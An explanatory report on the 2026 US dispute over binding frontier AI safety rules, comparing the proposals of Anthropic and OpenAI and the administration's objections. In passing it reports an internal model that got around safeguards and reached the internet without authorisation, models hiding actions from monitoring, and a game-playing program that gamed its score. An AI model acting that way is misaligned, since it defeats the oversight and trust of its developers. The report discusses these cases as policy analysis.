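# Government pressure on AI developers that favour binding safety rules: the conflict over frontier AI policy in the United States

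## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models in the United States want Congress to impose legal safety duties on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported such a law first, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, followed. President Donald Trump and several of his officials oppose it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles that range from compulsory risk assessment to limits on the pace of development. After the first part of the essay was published in September, Trump called fears about AI risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

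The administration has opposed a statute but has still intervened in the industry. In June 2026 it banned the export of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers to comply, Gold reported for CNN in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law whom Gold quotes, accepted that national security calls for discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process". *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation told Politico that his ad hoc measures were worse than anything President Joe Biden had proposed.

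The two sides disagree about whether control of AI should come from a statute with known procedures, or from company promises and case-by-case decisions by the executive, so neither side is simply for or against government control. Congress may soon have more influence on the outcome. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and take control in January 2027.

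### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classes a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold.

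The second model would fall under a threshold of 10^25, the figure that the European Union uses in its AI Act. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claims that Anthropic's lobbyists want the same figure in a federal law, according to *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?* in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. This is an opponent's account of Anthropic's position. A lower threshold would cover more companies, including smaller ones.

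These laws define catastrophic risk more narrowly than people do in conversation. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition covers a model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen, but not one that only repeats publicly accessible information. Mass unemployment, which Amodei also warns about, falls outside it.

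A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties or orders. Under SB 53, for example, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it or face a civil penalty. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court or agency can enforce as law. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) describes one such commitment, the accord of 29 September 2026 in which technology executives agreed with Trump on independent audits. Binding rules and voluntary commitments can have nearly identical content. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but legislated because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

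Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report an incident. Under floor preemption, the federal deadline would be a minimum standard, and California could keep its stricter 15-day deadline. Under ceiling preemption, California could no longer require reports in less than 30 days.

Both forms appear in the history of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The July text would bar states from placing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk on developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). By 19 November Trahan was calling for a floor rather than this ceiling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*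 (2026) reports.

### Federal policy in 2025

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the main binding federal rule written for frontier models. Gold describes what followed as a mixture of voluntary frameworks and efforts to preempt state law.

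The administration set out its own programme in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Krishnan, a White House adviser who left at the end of June 2026, helped to shape the plan. The plan treated AI chiefly as a race that the United States had to win, and it recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It also recommended that a centre in the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, but it did not propose a general duty to submit to testing.

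In the absence of a federal law, states began to pass their own. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that it was the country's first frontier AI safety law and that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. From then on, the administration had enacted state laws to oppose, and developers had a model for a federal law.

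### The companies

Three people speak for Anthropic in most of what follows. Amodei sets out its position in essays. Jack Clark, a co-founder, has long represented the company on policy. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, became its main representative in Washington in the summer of 2026, when he negotiated with officials to lift the export controls.

OpenAI's position has been less steady. On 15 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued at a conference that AI companies would pace their technology safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

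*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Google, which owns Google DeepMind, also support a coordinated slowdown for safety. Supporting a slowdown does not always mean supporting binding rules. Elon Musk, for example, welcomed Amodei's September essay, but his company xAI had already sued to overturn Colorado's AI law.

Meta and Nvidia have a different kind of access, through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House named their chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, to the council in March 2026, The Daily Signal reported. Nvidia makes the chips on which most frontier models run, and Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and openly downloadable models, as Parekh (2026) observes in *AI*. Trump also sometimes uses his influence over companies in their favour. In November 2026, according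 to Lau and colleagues, he lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned that month.

### The officials

Trump signs the executive orders and could veto a bill. Several departments under him also have power over AI developers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, helped lead the negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, heads the department that administers export controls. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

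Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are involved in the dispute because frontier models have become good at finding security flaws in software. Bessent has to consider banks and payment systems, and Cairncross advises the president on cybersecurity policy.

These officials do not always act together. In September 2026 Lutnick said that Anthropic had "gotten religion" and mended its relations with the government, but the Pentagon then made clear that its own blacklisting of the company still stood. Departments may therefore have different motives for their conduct.

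Sacks's office changed during the dispute. He became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, informally the "AI czar", in January 2025. He served as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of work in any 365. Private entities may pay such employees while they work for the government, as the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted in a letter about his post. Sacks was also a partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures.

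On 26 March 2026 Sacks said in a television interview that his time in that status was over, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role*. An administration official confirmed the departure to The Daily Signal. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, published in September, dates it to May. March is the better date because it comes from Sacks's own announcement. The choice of date doesn't matter for the attacks discussed here, since none of them falls between the two.

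He was in office when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the firms it covers, for instance by burdening their competitors. He had left by August 2026, when he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Both quotations and their dates come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan piece that takes his side. His criticisms of September and December 2026 also came after his departure.

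*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) therefore correctly describes Sacks as the former AI czar. But he co-chairs the president's advisory council and said when he left that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI framework, so he is not an ordinary private critic. His later remarks are good evidence of what people near the president think, but weaker evidence of what the government has decided.

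### Forms of pressure

Government pressure here means any use of official speech or power that raises the cost to a company of its position, whatever the motive. It has taken these forms:

- Public accusation, as in Sacks's charge of October 2025.
- Exclusion from contracts. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the defence supply chain after talks over military use broke down.
- Export control, a requirement of government permission before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Because foreign nationals work at AI companies, the ban of June 2026 shut some of Anthropic's own staff out of its models.
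- Investigation. Florida, for example, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over alleged harm to users, a subject some way from frontier policy.
- Lawsuits against state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department for this sole purpose.
- Private requests to companies or legislators. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, and the bill died, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

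Lawsuits and letters aimed at states reach a developer only indirectly, by removing or preventing laws of the kind it asks for.

Assessing each episode means establishing what the government did, what reason it gave, and whether the company's policy advocacy was a cause. The last is much the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be an official's own words linking the action to the advocacy. Without that, it helps to know whether a company with other views was treated the same way for the same conduct, and whether the stated reason would have been enough by itself. Timing proves little in Anthropic's case, because the company has argued for rules so persistently that almost any action against it will follow some piece of advocacy. Some disagreements with the government are also not about legislation. A company that limits how the military may use its models is taking a policy position,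 but a different one from support for a safety law.

### Chronology

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 2025: the White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- Late February 2026: talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon break down, and the Pentagon moves to exclude the company as a supply chain risk.
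- March 2026: the White House sends Congress a legislative framework on 20 March, and Sacks announces his departure six days later.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order on voluntary government review of new models. By 12 June the administration has placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace of development. Trump rejects the idea within two days.
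- 29 September 2026: Trump and technology executives agree on a voluntary safety accord.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes his principles for federal legislation, and OpenAI follows with its own proposal.
- January 2027: the new Congress convenes.

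## What binding rules have AI developers asked for?

Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for federal legislation eight days apart in June 2026. Both want Congress to require safety testing for frontier models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that does badly, while OpenAI would leave that decision to the developer.

Anthropic's position has also changed. In October it circulated a draft bill that set a high bar for stopping a model, but in November Amodei proposed letting regulators stop models still in training.

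### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. It combines duties for developers with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the political dispute is about the duties. Amodei's accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains the urgency by contrasting rapid AI progress with slow political institutions. He compares the institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, and writes that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

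The duties would apply to developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP of training computation and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days. A start-up with little revenue that trained such a model on a budget of $300 million would have no duties under the framework.

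Sacks was therefore right about the compute threshold that Anthropic wants in federal law, but the threshold alone gives a poor idea of whom the law would cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that only a small number of developers exceed it. A government agency would review the criteria every year. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and thinks the law might then have to supplement the FLOP count with a test of what a model can do.

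Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three. Anthropic takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, but its list of priorities omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that California's includes.

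Much of the framework concerns disclosure. A developer would publish a safety framework that explains how it evaluates each risk and decides whether to release a model, and that names the corporate officer responsible. The developer would have to follow its safety framework and certify to the agency each year that it had done so. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report on what its models can do, what protections it has in place and how much risk remains. The report would cover models that the company uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it offers to customers.

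Anthropic's standard for these reports is that someone who reads only the public version should reach about the same view of the overall risk as someone who knows everything the developer does. Developers could remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they noted what kind of material they had removed. A new model that is materially more capable in one of the four areas, or that ships with weaker safeguards, would need its own published documentation, known as a system card.

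Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them, the same deadline as California's. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them by hiding its actions from their monitoring during ordinary work, if this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. They would not have to report the same behaviour in a test they had designed to provoke it.

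Anthropic wants independent evaluators to check what developers report about themselves. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, work with the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the report, stating any disagreement with the company's estimate of each risk and whether the redactions were appropriate. The company could protect confidential information but could not otherwise stop the evaluator from publishing criticism.

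Few organisations can do this work today, and a developer that picks its own evaluator has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund might pay them. Ideally, it would like a government agency to be able to do all of this work itself. These are ideas for policymakers to develop, and without some version of them the reviews' independence would depend on the good faith of the companies under review.

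Developers would also need a security programme to protect their models from outside attackers and their own staff. They would regularly try to break into their own systems and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them.

### Penalties and the power to block

The agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, failed to publish its safety framework or failed to report an incident. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about safety compliance and protect employees who report concerns in good faith.

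Anthropic is less sure how the government should stop a dangerous model. It sees "much room for debate" and offers options in place of a single recommendation. In the main option, the agency would look for any of four failures:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications.
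- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on the release of further models until the developer had corrected the failure. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Three of the four failures are procedural, so a company that gave its evaluator too little access could lose the right to release new models even if nobody had shown that any of its models was dangerous. This gives companies some reason to grant the access an evaluator demands.

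The framework also protects against officials misusing these powers. Under the court-enforcement option, the agency would have to sue for a remedy rather than impose one itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could obtain a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A second protection is that the agency could act only on the listed failures, not on its own estimate of the risk. The drawback is that officials who rightly believed a model was dangerous could not use these powers if neither the developer nor the evaluator had assessed it as dangerous.

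Equal treatment is the protection most relevant to Anthropic's own history. The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standards, and it could not favour or penalise a developer for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. This would forbid the agency from using its safety powers to punish a company for its political opinions. A developer could challenge a remedy in an expedited court review. Anthropic proposed the protection a few months after the Pentagon had moved to exclude the company, so that dispute plausibly influenced the proposal, though any company facing a new regulator would want the same protection.

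### The draft bill of October 2026

By the autumn, Anthropic had turned the framework into draft legislation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a 16 October Politico report that cited three people with knowledge of the effort. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

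Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, but only the judge could order the suspension.

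The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Automated research, one of the four risks in the June framework, would not justify a suspension by itself.

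The word "imminent" could matter more than either number. A model that gives useful advice on making pathogens raises the chance of an attack at an unknown time by an unknown person, and a developer's lawyers could argue that this danger is grave but not imminent. The June framework's list of failures did not require imminence. It referred to a "significant" risk, and the framework would also have let the agency act on procedural failures alone. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA. That fairly describes the bill's general design, but on the power to block, the draft as reported is at the cautious end of the range Anthropic offered in June.

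The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. By October the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and the federal government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the company had reason to want a single authority, procedure and court. The clause would protect its competitors equally. It is unclear from the reported wording whether the clause would prevent an export control like the one of June 2026, which restricted foreign access but did not formally order a suspension.

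Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill Anthropic pitched would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. It would instead require developers, under federal law, to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Much of the bill's language resembles that of SB 53.

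In June Anthropic had accepted preemption on two conditions. The federal law had to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and it could displace state law only in the specific areas Congress had chosen to take over. The draft plausibly meets the second condition. It is harder to see how it meets the first, since it lets the government stop a model in fewer circumstances than the framework's broader options would.

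Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei presented his essay of 30 November as "an early outline" of legislation for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give detailed accounts of the five principles:

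- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before its release, and they would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
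- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, independent evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei takes bank supervision as his example.
- A model much more capable than those before it could not help to build its successor for an initial period of 60 to 90 days.
- Regulators could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

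The biggest change since June is that the rules would apply before release. The June framework asked developers to report on risky internal models, but its proposed remedies concerned deployment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Rules that applied only at release would have come too late for that model.

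The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with little human involvement. Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but wants to prevent models from building their successors without people. During the wait, human researchers could study the new model, and the company could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

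If each model in a fully automated sequence had to wait 60 days before it could work on the next, there could be only about six generations in a year, even if training took no time. With a 90-day wait, there could be only about four. Older models could still help with research, so the rule would slow an automated loop more than it would slow ordinary AI-assisted work. A statute would also have to define "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making a series of improvements that were each too small to count.

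For the broader limit on pace, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. His essay gives no figures for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models. The proposal's strictness would therefore depend largely on where that agency set them.

On state law, he wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". Six weeks earlier, his company was circulating a draft that would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The emphasis has clearly changed, though the two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption.

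Amodei also opposes any weakening of civil liability, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. But he rejects the view that the threat of lawsuits is enough to make AI safe without regulation.

### What Anthropic already does voluntarily

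Alongside the principles, Amodei listed steps that Anthropic has taken without a law requiring them. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January and may delay it further. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security and related work, and more than 100 others are following. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Embedded evaluators have also started work.

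Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller internal research projects continue. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. That pace is another reason to doubt how much the delay slows the company overall.

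Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude might separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days and the legal wait that Amodei proposes would add between 360 and 540 days.

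Amodei describes these measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them. He wants a law partly because companies can drop such measures, and one company that ignored good practice could endanger the public whatever the others did. He favours compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

Some critics who share his fears doubt that his rules would bind companies in practice. thezvi supports required risk reports but expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could easily satisfy the letter of the requirement. He also accuses Anthropic of having written one safety document to comply with SB 53 while it keeps another for its real decisions, and claims that companies, to protect their intellectual property, have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. If that is right, a statute would have to specify what "employee-like access" includes. Representative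 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control instead of a slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" and that elected governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules. Khan (2026) reprints the document with notes on each provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security + Technology.

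Companies would evaluate their models for risks related to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, misalignment, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would put safeguards in place and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable. They would also publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and large frontier developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Khan notes that these audits would check whether a company had complied with its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. Anthropic's evaluators would have to examine the reports and redactions.

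The most important provision is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. It goes further than the executive order of the same week, which asked for voluntary review, but CAISI could not block a release. Once a deadline passed, the developer could release the model even if CAISI had not finished. Khan concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release.

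A completed evaluation could still influence a company, because a developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would face public criticism and perhaps lawsuits. OpenAI's plan would allow such lawsuits by including liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour (a general exemption for companies that follow the rules). But OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves Congress to write the legal standard. Until that is done, it is hard to know how much the liability would deter companies.

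OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the common elements of the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt state rules on the same frontier safety risks. Khan sees the greatest danger in preemption coming first, because SB 53 would then lose its force before its replacement could work. Congress can cancel state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests the federal system depends on, and there is no agreed way yet to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal tests were ready.

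The blueprint also leaves its threshold and the term "severe risk" undefined. Khan points out that audits and evaluations could add a cost for any start-up entering the frontier market, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays. Anthropic proposed figures for deciding who is covered, which Congress can debate, whereas OpenAI promised not to burden small companies but did not provide a rule to protect them.

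OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. This would give the government access to models and expertise it lacks, but it would also let the regulated companies help write their own tests. Khan observes that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could instead build the capacity to do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent.

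On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Six days later Altman claimed that companies would pace their technology safely without regulation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's requests for binding rules. A company can want mandatory safety tests and still want to set its own pace, but OpenAI had written in its June blueprint that democratic processes should also decide the pace of AI innovation. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman came closer to the blueprint, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on superintelligence. Their plan is much less developed than the blueprint, and Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

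### The other companies

Common Dreams judges Amodei's November proposal more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These companies have mostly supported general aims. Google DeepMind, for example, has suggested an industry standards body, but it could bind a company only if a statute gave it authority or the company chose to join. A legal waiting period would affect Google directly because, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's essay appeared.

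Musk's position shows that a public endorsement can involve little agreement. He answered Amodei's September essay with the words "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* does not count this as a full endorsement of the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, a company could keep building and using ever more capable models internally, which is the activity Amodei most wants to slow.

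Amodei also wants to combine domestic safety rules with strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so that rivals cannot catch up while American companies slow down. Nvidia sells those chips, so it has a commercial reason to dislike this part of his programme, and Huang had already disagreed with Amodei about China. Nvidia's opposition on exports is not enough to infer its view of requirements for risk reports or independent evaluators, which would fall mainly on its customers.

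Of the four proposals detailed enough to compare, only OpenAI's would give no public authority the power to stop a model's release:

| | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Amodei's principles (November 2026) | OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Developers of the most powerful models; no computation threshold reported | Companies at or near the frontier; no figure | Frontier developers; threshold undefined |
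| Testing | By the developer, with a published review by an independent evaluator | By the developer, with periodic assessment by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | By agencies or licensed outside bodies, with embedded evaluators | By the developer and, before release, by CAISI; yearly outside audit |
| Power to block | Several options, including bans on new releases and court orders | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for imminent risks above the damage or casualty threshold | Regulators, over release, training and internal use | None; release can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline |
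| Preemption | Only under a federal law as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only in specific areas | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Mainly a floor; states can go further in most areas | Overrides state rules on the same frontier safety risks |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity under state law | No provision reported | Existing liability stays; compliance is no defence | Liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour |

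## Why do administration figures oppose these rules?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear of AI to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. This is the best-known argument against the company. He and others also argue that safety rules would delay new models, help China, add needlessly to existing law and give an agency too much power. Some of the arguments come from serving officials, others from former officials and allies. Several Republicans reject at least some of these arguments.

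### The exchange between Clark and Sacks

Sacks was responding to a speech that Jack Clark had given at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October in issue 431 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). Clark recalled seeing frightening shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding clothes on a chair. With AI, he argued, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He was optimistic about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid".

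Clark was afraid partly because developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goal they intend. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It never finished the race, because it scored more by circling the same spot, hitting walls and catching fire as it went. Clark also saw models starting to write parts of their successors' code. He added that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

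His policy requests were modest. He wanted the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. He named no bill in the speech and did not ask for licences or limits on training. But a suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and to his wish to have policies ready for such a crisis.

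Sacks replied on X the next day with the charge of regulatory capture. He added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This second accusation had little to do with the speech and fits SB 53 better, since Newsom had signed that law two weeks earlier with Anthropic's support. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described the post as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months.

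Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, noting that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and held a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. He wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's bill, SB 53, because it could not wait for Congress. He said that the bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.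 He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because they are among its most important customers. That gives the company a reason to want many start-ups, though not ones that train competing models.

### The regulatory capture argument

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, summarises the charge that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. The argument's premises are that safety rules carry fixed costs, that large companies bear those costs more easily, that the risks are exaggerated, and that the companies asking for rules want that advantage.

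The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory behind such charges in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies that each stand to gain a lot will organise to get it, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not organise against it. He listed control over the entry of new competitors and power over substitutes for an industry's products among the benefits it might seek. In AI, compliance costs could keep out new competitors, and limits on openly downloadable models could suppress a substitute for paid access to Claude or ChatGPT.

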